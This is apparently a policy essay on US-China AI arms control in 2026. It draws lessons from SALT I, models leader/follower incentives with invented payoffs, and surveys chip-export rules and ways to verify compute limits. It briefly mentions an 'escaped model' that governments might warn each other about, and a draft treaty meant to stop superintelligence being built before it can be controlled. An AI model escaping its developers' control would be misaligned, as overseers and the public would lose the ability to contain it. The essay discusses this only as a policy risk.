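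A deadline can help negotiators reach an agreement, but it can also lead them to accept a worse one. Smith thought a planned summit creates pressure to reach some kind of agreement, especially for the visiting leader, and most of all if that leader faces an election within six months. Kissinger was proud that SALT I had taken only two and a half years, compared with four for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without the summit, the SALT I talks might have produced a better agreement or none at all.

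Voters may notice an agreement's numbers even if they miss its depth. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States. The day before the signing, Marshall Wright, an official who dealt with Congress, warned that only the "most sophisticated 5%" of Americans would accept the administration's explanation. Yet the United States led in missile warheads, which mattered more, with about 5,900 to the Soviets' 3,700 by the White House's count. People could easily object to the launcher totals and overlook that lead. A pledge to keep humans in control has no numbers to compare, so it is politically safer than almost any numerical limit.

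Even if leaders prefer agreements that are easy to announce, they need not drop verification first. They can keep it and accept weaker limits, which is roughly what the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. Satellites could already count missile silos, and both sides promised not to interfere with them, so verification was easy and the agreement's main weakness was its limits. Verifying human control would require far more access. So far, Washington and Beijing have offered neither verification nor demanding limits.

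### What the summit date did to SALT I

Nixon's popularity fell sharply after he sent troops into Cambodia in 1970, and Kissinger recalled that Nixon hoped a dramatic peace move would paralyse the antiwar protesters. Nixon became more interested in a summit with the Soviet Union as the 1972 election approached. In August 1971 the two governments scheduled it for the following May, less than six months before the vote. By February 1972, Kissinger had agreed to try to finish the missile talks in time for the summit.

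The rush led to mistakes. Nixon kept Smith's delegation in Helsinki to avoid sharing the credit with Smith, so the leaders bargained over technical details without most of their experts. They agreed that neither side could enlarge its missile silos by more than 15 per cent. Kissinger did not realise that making a silo 15 per cent wider adds about 32 per cent to its volume (1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.32), enough to fit a new Soviet missile that he knew about. The Soviets then insisted on signing that evening, and the delegations finished the text on their way to Moscow. It contained errors, so Nixon and Brezhnev signed corrected copies in private the next day.

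Even so, the State Department historians concluded that the summit did not fundamentally change the agreements, because negotiators had settled most of the important terms beforehand. The summit's date may still have affected those terms, since Kissinger made some of the earlier concessions after the summit was scheduled. In April 1972, for example, he accepted a Soviet proposal that gave Moscow many more submarine missiles. Smith wanted to try for better terms, but Nixon dismissed the idea.

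The figures below come from the Reagan Library study and from Kieninger.

| | United States | Soviet Union | What the limit changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,607 | The United States was building none, and the Soviets could finish those under construction |
| Submarine missile launchers | Up to 710 | Up to 950 | Kissinger thought it held the Soviets to 62 submarines instead of 80, but many analysts found 80 too high |
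| Warheads per missile | No limit | No limit | Nothing |
| Missile defence sites | 2 | 2 | Little for the United States at first, more later |

Downs and colleagues count the Interim Agreement as shallow because it froze the number of land-based launchers at existing levels. It looks deeper by their other standard, which compares an agreement with the earlier trend, because the Soviets had been adding land-based missiles quickly. Nobody knows how long they would have continued.

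SALT I's biggest gap was that it did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. New technology let one missile carry several, each aimed at a different target. In 1969 Smith had warned that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon and Kissinger left these warheads out because they expected the United States to stay ahead. But the Soviets began deploying their own in 1974 and added about 500 a year. A later summit would probably not have closed this gap, because the White House wanted the weapons. SALT I was therefore shallow more because of military plans than the deadline.

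The Pentagon had planned 12 defensive sites, but Congress seemed unlikely to pay for more than two, so the ABM Treaty's limit on sites at first required little of the United States. In the 1980s, however, the Reagan administration wanted much more advanced defences, and the treaty hindered testing them. An agreement can therefore become more constraining without any change to its text if a state later wants to do what it forbids.

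SALT I also kept the two sides talking. The Interim Agreement committed them to "active follow-on negotiations" towards a fuller agreement (Ruhr University Bochum, *SALT I, 1972*, 1972). American and Soviet leaders met five times in the four years from 1972, as many times as in the previous 27 years. The historian Giordana Pulcini asks whether the 1972 summit was a lost opportunity or the start of a process that led to greater results. It was probably both, since the arsenals grew for years but the negotiators who later agreed real cuts had a record of earlier bargaining to work from.

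### The pledges on human control and the incident channel

The 2024 pledge on human control over nuclear weapons required little change from either state. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution article (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), says that the two sides negotiated the timing and context of the announcement but not adherence to the policy. Each had its own reasons to keep humans in control and would have done so whatever the other decided. MacCarthy and Schonander mean this as praise, but it also describes an agreement with almost no depth.

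The pledge might still matter later. If generals in either country wanted to automate a launch decision, they would have to break their president's public promise, and opponents inside the government could use that against them. The pledge would then start to act as a restraint, as the ABM Treaty did. But a secret programme would not cause this embarrassment.

The wider November 2026 understanding on military decisions in general looks even more like a headline agreement. Bessent presented it as one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him as saying that it had "nothing to do with competition". Bessent meant this as reassurance, but a serious limit on military AI would affect competition, because each side hopes to gain from faster and more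 autonomous weapons. Eleven days after the summit, an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for its new Autonomous Warfare Command. There is no public sign that the understanding changed those plans.

Governments with different aims can also agree on the same words. In July 2026, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel, the former US diplomat, points out that such terms can mean protecting users, or protecting domestic technology and national security from foreigners. Two governments could therefore both promise controllable AI and then do quite different things.

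The incident channel is more modest than a promise about all military decisions, but it could change more. For example, it could lead one government to warn the other about an escaped model that it would otherwise have kept quiet about. But the channel only works if the other side answers. When a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, and the PLA did not connect the call. Without staff, rules and regular practice, calls on the AI channel could easily go unanswered too.

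Kimmel suggests that governments might want to talk but do nothing so that they can list something positive after a tense summit, look responsible, or delay binding rules. Announcing a crisis channel is enough for any of these purposes, though only a working one would be of practical help in a crisis.

### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, two days after Trump and Xi met, a UN-backed conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but the countries did not commit to making it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) stressed the missing commitment, while The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) stressed the progress. Both headlines are accurate, but they could leave readers with quite different impressions.

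Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control. Most states favoured a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. The talks take place under a treaty on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so any one of these countries can block them. Downs and colleagues note that agreements with many members tend to be shallow, and a consensus rule makes this more likely.

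Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could focus on its shortcomings. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, complained of a "watered-down mandate". For now, states have to keep sending delegates but don't have to change any weapons programme. Still, drafting a text forces governments to argue over definitions, which Washington and Beijing have avoided in their own pledges. If governments agree on what human control means, the two countries could use that definition.

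### Whether to sign shallow agreements

The free-market think tank R Street published *AI Dialogue with China*, subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", just before the May 2026 summit. R Street favours discussing shared risks and setting up ways to manage crises, but fears that talks will drift into limits that only the honest side obeys. It cites Japan's exit from the interwar naval treaties and the secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union began soon after signing the 1972 convention banning such weapons. Because R Street considers limits on AI nearly impossible to verify, it wants the Treasury to avoid all binding commitments, including measurable ones that would look good at a summit.

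The biological weapons case is a strong argument against demanding agreements without verification, but a weaker one against headline agreements, because a state loses very little by honouring a promise to do what it was already doing. R Street also cites the Cold War hotline as a model of useful communication, but the hotline rested on a signed agreement that specified the equipment. Refusing to sign anything could prevent governments from agreeing on the practical details that make a channel work.

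MacCarthy and Schonander propose that technical experts from each government meet regularly to compare how they test models and to reduce specific risks, such as models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Their plan avoids binding limits and bargaining, so neither side would adopt a safety measure on condition that the other did the same. The two sides might agree on red lines later, once they had built some trust.

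This plan could do good even though it contains no promises. A laboratory that learns a better way to test a model may use it even if nothing obliges it to. Downs and colleagues themselves say that new ideas, technology and prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement has. But the plan works only for measures that each side would want to take even if the other did not. If a company or an army thought restraint would let its rival take the lead, learning about the rival's methods would not change its mind.

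Others see early declarations as a first step. Kimmel argues that a statement from the two presidents gives officials political cover to do practical work, which could begin with modest exchanges of information and become more ambitious. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, people who want disarmament have often supported limited treaties for a similar reason, while those who care most about stability tend to see partial measures as missed opportunities.

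Leaders who want something to announce can give officials political cover, as Kimmel hopes, but they can also delay useful work by waiting for the right ceremony. In May 1971, American and Soviet negotiators were discussing steps to prevent an accidental nuclear war. Nixon and Kissinger decided to hold the agreement back for a high-level meeting, perhaps a summit that autumn. The two governments signed it in September without a summit.

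The case for a declaration is stronger when the declaration commits the parties to a next step. The 1972 US-Soviet Interim Agreement was due to expire after five years, so both governments had a reason to negotiate a replacement. The 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons has no expiry date and does not require another meeting. The September 2026 texts set the next exchange on AI for November, but that month seems to have passed without one.

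## How being ahead or behind changes the appeal of limits

A limit on AI requires the leading country to give up an advantage, and it gives the country behind some assurance that the gap will stop growing. How much the leader gives up depends on whether a lead in AI can become permanent. If rivals always catch up within a year, a lead is worth about a year of better products and weapons, but if the leader could stop everyone else from catching up, its lead might be worth more than anything a treaty could offer.

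People who expect a lead in AI to be permanent usually argue that AI will do more and more of the research on its successors, so a small head start would compound. The leader might also use its systems to break into a rival's computers and slow the rival's work. Doubters reply that ideas, staff and stolen files move between companies, and that a developer can copy much of what a rival's model does by studying its answers. Nobody has settled the argument, so governments have to guess whether a lead would last.

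### An example with a leader and a follower

Suppose that a lasting monopoly on powerful AI is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser. If the two countries race and neither gets a monopoly, each ends up with 30. If they agree on a limit and both keep it, each gets 45, because they spend less and take fewer risks. The leader would win any monopoly with probability 0.8, and the follower with probability 0.2. (These numbers are invented too.)

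Let p now stand for the chance that a monopoly arises at all. By racing, the leader can expect

80p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 50p

and the follower can expect

20p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 10p

The leader prefers the limit only if 30 + 50p is less than 45, which means p is below 0.3. The follower always prefers the limit, since racing never gives it more than 30.

| Chance of a lasting monopoly | Leader's value from racing | Follower's value from racing | Who prefers a limit worth 45 to each |
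|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | Both |
| 0.3 | 45 | 27 | Follower (the leader is indifferent) |
| 0.5 | 55 | 25 | Follower |
| 0.8 | 70 | 22 | Follower |

At p = 0.5, the two countries get a combined 80 by racing and 90 by keeping the limit. An unequal limit could divide the extra 10 so that both do better than by racing, for instance if it were worth 62 to the leader and 28 to the follower. Such a limit might be a ceiling that lets the leader keep more chips.

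But the follower will accept such terms only if it shares the leader's view of the future. If it thinks a monopoly has only a 10 per cent chance of arising, it expects 29 from racing and turns down terms worth 28. It also turns them down if it expects to draw level soon, because with an even chance of winning it would expect 40 from racing at p = 0.5. China's leaders think they can catch up, and they have refused unequal terms on nuclear weapons for years.

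A shared danger changes the leader's choice more than the follower's. Suppose that racing could cause a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 100. If the leader has an even chance of a monopoly (p = 0.5), a 10 per cent chance of disaster reduces its expected payoff from racing from 55 to 45, the same as it would get from the equal limit. At p = 0.8, the chance of disaster would have to be 25 per cent to make the two options equal. A leader that is confident of a monopoly will therefore accept a large risk of disaster to get it, though a frightening incident could raise its estimate of that risk.

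Treasury Secretary Bessent talks as if p were close to 1. In September 2026 he said that if China pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). He concluded that America must win. But someone who believes this also risks a great deal by racing. If losing were worth -100 to the leader instead of 0, racing at p = 0.5 would be worth 45, the same as the limit. A limit can therefore serve as insurance for a leader that fears losing enough, provided it trusts the follower to comply.

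### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The example assumes that both countries keep the limit. Whether they would want to keep it depends on what one could gain by racing while the other held back.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together, unless one of them runs off after a hare.

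The same invented values can produce either game. In this simplified example, the two countries are evenly matched, and a country racing alone is sure to win any monopoly that arises.

| What both countries believe | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monopoly has a 50 per cent chance | 45 | 65 | 40 | 15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A monopoly has a 10 per cent chance | 45 | 37 | 32 | 27 | Stag hunt |
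| A monopoly has a 50 per cent chance, and any racing has a 30 per cent chance of disaster | 45 | 35 | 10 | −15 | Stag hunt |

If a monopoly is fairly likely, each country has a reason to cheat even if it is certain that the other will comply, because cheating gets it 65 instead of 45. Only a good chance of being caught and punished would remove that reason. If leads are short, or racing is dangerous enough, a country that cheats while its rival complies ends up worse off. Each country then mainly needs assurance that the other is holding back, which talks or limited monitoring might provide.

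The two stag hunts require different amounts of trust. Where a monopoly is unlikely, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 39 per cent chance that its rival will too. Where the danger is a disaster but a monopoly is still quite possible, that chance needs to be at least 71 per cent, because a country that held back alone would still face the risk of disaster and have no chance of winning. So two rivals that fear disaster have a reason to cooperate, but they still need to check on each other.

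Verification also stops being useful if a monopoly has more than a 75 per cent chance of arising and there is no risk of disaster, because even evenly matched countries would then rather race than have a limit that both kept perfectly. Daley (2026) makes the general point in *Proving the Negative* that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none.

### How far ahead the United States is

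The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one index. Every leading model on it since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap that has ranged from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

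Chinese accounts tend to give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. The American lead of 2.7 per cent in March 2026 comes from Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Caixin Global (2026), summarising the Stanford report that published the figure, concluded that the gap had largely closed. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent and called that the lowest on record. That may be the 2.7 per cent figure rounded up.

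A model can please people who ask it everyday questions and still be far behind at harder tasks. Skill at cyberattacks matters more for arms control than the Arena votes, and a British and American study tested it in July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from China, scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

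The gap may be narrower by another measure. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been only four months behind the best closed models since January. Many strong open-weight models are Chinese, but this finding compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. These comparisons also leave out any models that companies have not released.

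The gap in chips is far wider. McGuire expected China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. This is compatible with Chinese chips' 41 per cent share of shipments within China, because that share describes only the Chinese market. According to Fudan University, private investment in AI is also about 23 times higher in the United States than in China.

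Despite this, Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders, partly through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of more capable American ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. In a memorandum earlier that year, the White House complained of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns".

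Distillation makes a permanent lead less likely, but a company that depends on it will struggle to overtake the company it copies. Distillation also fails when the leader blocks suspicious users or does not release its best model. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking it. The Chinese company Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026, but the new safeguards helped delay it, and US chip rules could push it into 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources.

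Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. That would be only a month more than CAISI's April estimate and well within the range Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. The evidence therefore suggests that the US has had a real lead for years, but not a monopoly. It does not show whether this will continue over the next few years, which is what p depends on.

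### Chips that China can buy or rent

The Trump administration lets China buy some advanced chips while trying to keep it from getting the best ones. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Before that, it presumed it would refuse them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sales of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, American customers must not face delays, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment.

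These sales could still be large, since each approved company is allowed 75,000 H200s, 50% more than the 50,000 chips in the earlier example of a training run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, which helps it build better models. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in May that it would be "dumb" to sell technology to a country that could reverse engineer it and leapfrog the United States.

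Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, still the most advanced chip it could get with a licence. He put this down to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported.

Chinese companies have also used data centres abroad to rent chips that they could not import. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, is meant to stop this. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule applies worldwide and requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies.

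"Significant" means more than 12 million units on an official scale of processing performance. The H200 rates below 21,000 on that scale, so reaching the threshold takes at least 570 of them, a small fraction of what a leading company would use to train a model. Chips in linked data centres count together, so operators cannot get round the rule by splitting the work between sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

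The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where American officials fear buyers will pass them on. American-owned customers in those countries can qualify for an exemption.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the interval could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Those people have an interest in the outcome, and the rule is less strict than a complete cut-off because it allows licences and smaller amounts of rented computing.

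The Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, helped write the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the bureau belongs to the Commerce Department. Treasury Secretary Bessent went to Shenzhen to advance the AI dialogue in the same week that the rule made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad.

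### Leverage or containment

American hawks argue that export controls will eventually make China negotiate seriously. McGuire, who wants the controls tightened, rejects two other ways of changing Beijing's attitude: relaxing the controls and trusting China, and waiting for a disaster to frighten its leaders. The argument is that if the Chinese government saw a wide and growing gap between American AI and its own, it would welcome even modest limits on American AI. It would also keep its side of the deal, because the Americans could use their better models to detect and punish cheating.

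The worked example supports only part of this. If tighter controls raise the leader's chance of winning a monopoly from 0.8 to 0.9, the follower's value from racing at p = 0.5 falls from 25 to 20, so a limit appeals to it more. But the leader's value rises from 55 to 60, so a limit appeals to it less. The threshold above which the leader refuses an equal limit drops from p = 0.3 to p = 0.25. Since the follower was already willing to sign, the tighter controls make an equal agreement harder to reach.

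Pressure can still win better terms for the leader, because the follower would now accept any limit worth more than 20 to it. McGuire could reasonably answer that the United States should want an unequal limit. But the follower would accept one only if it believed it was losing and trusted the leader not to demand more once the gap had grown.

Beijing may conclude instead that limits are another form of containment. Fudan University describes American policy as a "binary logic" of keeping the United States dominant and stopping China from catching up. A ceiling on training runs would hold down Chinese computing power, as the chip rules do, so a Chinese official might see little difference between the two. This view would fit a tradition that treats arms control as a tool of the stronger side. Fudan University also expects China to avoid relying on foreign chips that could be cut off, which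 is consistent with the weak demand for the H200. As China makes more of its own chips, Washington has less leverage from threatening to withhold them.

Export controls are leverage only if Washington would relax them in return for something. McGuire wants to keep them out of the dialogue, and Bessent has not publicly offered to trade them. If the controls will stay regardless of what China agrees to, they give China no reason to agree. But trading chips for promises would be a bad bargain for the United States, because it could not take the chips back if China broke its word, and without verification it might never find out. A trade would make more sense in stages, with Washington releasing some chips each time inspectors confirmed that China had complied.

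The record so far does not settle the dispute. Washington has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022. Since then, Beijing has attended the Geneva talks, made the pledge on nuclear weapons, and agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The controls haven't stopped Beijing from talking, but it has not accepted a limit on its own AI. McGuire would say that the controls have had too many loopholes for this to be a fair test.

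The November rule should provide better evidence because it closes one of the larger loopholes. The AI session planned for that month apparently did not take place, but no public evidence shows that this was a Chinese response to the rule, and Xi still met Trump on the day it took effect.

### Bessent's claim that America can talk because it leads

In May 2026, Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", according to Fudan University. He called keeping that lead "of utmost importance" and said the lead was why China was interested in guardrails.

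This is a plausible account of why the two sides talk. A president whose country is ahead can more easily answer critics who say he is negotiating out of weakness, and the follower in the worked example wants a limit. But the account is hard to test because the United States has been ahead throughout, including in 2024, when the Geneva talks achieved nothing, and in 2025, when there were no talks. McGuire also reports that Beijing had long wanted a dialogue on AI safety, so its interest did not begin with Bessent's show of strength.

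The claim is much weaker as a reason to expect limits. A leading country whose controls work has the least reason to accept restrictions on itself, because it expects to gain the most by carrying on. American policy has followed this pattern. Bessent's proposed protocol was aimed at criminals and terrorists, and would have required the United States to give up little. In September, Trump gave the American lead as his reason for avoiding new guardrails, ChinaTechNews reported. In November, Bessent described American laboratories' technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who sees the lead as a defence would expect any limit that narrowed it to make the country less safe.

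Weisiger adds that both governments have a reason to hide any interest in arms control, because a state that seems eager invites its rival to demand concessions in other disputes, such as trade or Taiwan. The state that is ahead can wait longer, so it has more to gain by looking indifferent. What American officials say might therefore reveal little about whether they privately want a ceiling.

The country that is ahead has more reason to accept a limit if it expects to lose its lead. If Nixon and Kissinger had foreseen how quickly the Soviets would deploy missiles with multiple warheads, they would have found limiting such missiles in SALT I more attractive. But if the country that is behind also expects to catch up, it will want to wait until it can bargain as an equal. The two are most likely to agree when neither is sure how the gap will change.

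Daley suggests a more modest bargain for that situation. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but both could keep building more powerful models. Each would give up some secrecy in return for a warning before its rival made a sudden advance. A country that feared falling behind might welcome this. A country that expected to keep its lead would have no reason to join, because the warning would give its rival time to respond.

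## What verification would ask each state to open to a rival

Even a modest bargain, such as declaring large training runs in advance, would require each government to let its rival check something it now keeps to itself. Sovereignty here means a state's right to refuse outsiders entry, information and a part in its decisions. An inspector counting chips would need entry to a building. A register of chips would reveal information without anyone crossing a border. A joint body that could halt a training run would take part in a state's decisions, which its government might resent even if the body learned no secrets.

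Officials can cite sovereignty whatever their reason for refusing inspections, so it helps to ask what would satisfy them. Someone who objects on principle would still object if the inspectors learned nothing, but might accept rules that both countries had written and that applied equally to both. Cai Cuihong's complaint about compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined is mostly an objection of principle. A general who fears espionage would care less about who wrote the rules, and might accept a sealed device that reported only whether a site was complying. An AI company worried about competitors learning its methods might accept thorough inspections if it trusted the inspectors to keep its secrets and could sue them if they didn't.

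In practice, objections often mix security and commercial concerns. Daley notes that someone monitoring a cluster of chips could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. The same monitoring could reveal how a leading laboratory organises its training, which is both a commercial and a military secret.

### Finding and counting the chips

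Satellite pictures and electricity data need the least cooperation, because they can reveal a large data centre's bulky cooling equipment and heavy power use. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that satellite pictures are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one.

Small sites are also much harder to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip. They are unsure about sites with the equivalent of 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

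A chip register would fill some of the gaps. Owners would declare the number and location of their AI chips and update the record after each sale. New chips are fairly easy to register because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. The millions already in use are harder to register because nobody has kept a central record of them.

Inspectors could visit a declared site and check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. If the operator had secretly moved 5 per cent of the chips, a sample of 60 would give inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras and guarded exits could stop the operator from moving chips between visits. Inspectors would not need to read any software, so a company could tolerate these checks more easily than most inspections. But even a perfect count at declared sites would not reveal chips that the owner never declared.

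### Finding out what the chips are doing

To check a ceiling on training, inspectors also need to know how the operator uses the chips. One method starts with detailed records, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved during training. A verifier repeats only small parts of the run and sees whether the results match. This could expose a false record, but it requires a data centre that both countries trust not to leak the code, data or model. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures a government might guard this information as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons.

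The records also have to be nearly complete. In the earlier example, a training run on fifty thousand chips reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 58 days. That run uses 2.9 million chip-days, or 16 per cent of the roughly 18 million the data centre has in a year. To show that no such run took place, the operator must therefore account for more than 84 per cent of the year's chip-days. If the country had ten such data centres and could spread one run across them, it would have to account for more than 98 per cent.

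Even honest records could leave a large gap between declared and actual computation. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator who declares 10<sup>25</sup> operations might have performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A cheat could hide other work in that gap.

Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires far less. An operator could divide its chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras, without seeing any code. But the limits might also slow permitted work with images and video, and they could become ineffective if developers find better ways to train across slow connections.

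Power readings could also help inspectors detect training, although a state might disguise it as ordinary use by running it about 20 per cent slower. Inspectors would do better if they first watched an approved task run, with access to its code, and recorded its power pattern. Afterwards they would need only the readings, at least until the operator changed the software.

### Chips that report on themselves

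A chip can help prove its location by answering a signal from a server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the chip's answer within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. The chip could delay its answer to seem further away, but it could not make the signal travel faster. The method fails if someone copies the secret key that identifies the chip, because another computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

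Reporting on the chip's work takes more hardware. One design puts a second, secure processor beside the AI chip and seals both in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could check the chip's activity against the operator's records, or stop the chip from joining a forbidden run. Each country would have to believe that the other had not hidden a way into the device.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected one version of this device to take one or two years to develop, and about another year to produce and fit to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms and thought ideal ones were still two to five years away. Governments therefore face an awkward choice between the measures they could use soonest, which mostly put foreigners inside data centres, and measures that might keep foreigners out but still need years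 of engineering.

### Interviews and the measures compared

Interviews need no new technology and can reveal what sensors miss, such as a secret project at an undeclared site. But staff have to feel safe enough to speak. Scher and Thiergart want interviews held on neutral ground, while the 2025 draft agreement would allow a researcher's own government to oversee them. A Chinese engineer would probably not report a Chinese violation with a government official in the room. Whistleblowers and their families could also get asylum under the draft, which either government might see as an invitation for its best scientists to defect.

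The development times in the table come from Scher and Thiergart and are counted from November 2024. The objectors are inferred from who would lose secrets or control, because nobody has asked every ministry and company what it would accept.

| Measure | What it shows | Access it needs | Time to develop | Likely objectors | Legal obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power data | Large sites, but not what they compute | No entry, though utilities may have to share records | Under a year | Armed forces in both countries | Few for satellites; confidentiality rules for power records |
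| Chip register | Who owns declared chips and where they are | Owners' records | Under a year | US cloud companies; Chinese security officials and owners of smuggled chips | US owners need a legal duty to report; Chinese data and secrecy laws |
| Data-centre inspections | Whether declared chips are present | Entry, cameras and serial numbers | Under a year for counting; under two for monitoring exits | US companies and the Pentagon; the PLA and Chinese security agencies | US search and export rules; Chinese secrecy law |
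| Limits on connections | Whether groups of chips could join a large run | Entry and cameras, but no code | Under a year | Cloud companies in both countries | As for inspections |
| Records and repeated runs | Whether a declared run happened as described | Code, data and saved models | One to five years for repeating runs | AI laboratories and security agencies in both countries | Trade secrets law, US export rules and Chinese data law |
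| Chips that report location | Roughly where each chip is | Secure keys and a connection | Two to four years | Nvidia; Chinese cyberspace officials | No US mandate yet; Chinese cybersecurity law |
| Chips that report workload | Whether the work breaks a rule | A trusted processor with access to the chip | Two to five years | Chipmakers, laboratories and armed forces in both countries | As for location, plus secrecy and trade secrets law |
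| Staff interviews | Hidden projects and false records | Private access to people | Under a year | US laboratories; the Chinese Party and security services | US right to silence; Chinese espionage and secrecy laws |

American law would complicate inspections. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches, so inspectors would usually need a warrant if the owner did not consent. US export rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. The US government might therefore have to license a Chinese inspector to see technology that China cannot buy.

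In China, the Data Security Law restricts what organisations can give to foreign authorities, and the 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law covers documents and data related to national security. An engineer who answered an inspector's questions without permission could be prosecuted as a spy. Both countries could change their laws to carry out an agreement, but that would be easier in China than in the United States, where Congress is divided.

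### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most demanding proposal is a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. The institute is an American group that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence until someone knows how to control it. The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, and require supervision of those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.

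Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites. It would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The limit is low because 16 H100s, used efficiently, could reach the supervised level in about a week, though they would take two years to reach the banned one.

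Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to attend a supervised run and approve it in writing before it began, so either could block it. The developer would give staff of a joint technical body supervised access to all its code and data, and the body would pass everything it learned to both governments. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, but they could remember what they read. The draft also allows for equipment that could switch chips off remotely, and for auditors from the two countries inside selected organisations.

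Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead and might leak sensitive information. They accept both drawbacks because they think the alternative is a serious risk of human extinction. A government might agree if it shared that belief. Otherwise, it would see the plan as letting its main rival read its companies' code and veto their work.

Even this draft would let a state refuse some inspections. A challenge inspection, a visit to a site that a state suspects, would need the consent of the agreement's executive council. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. If both agreed, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year and could reject individual inspectors.

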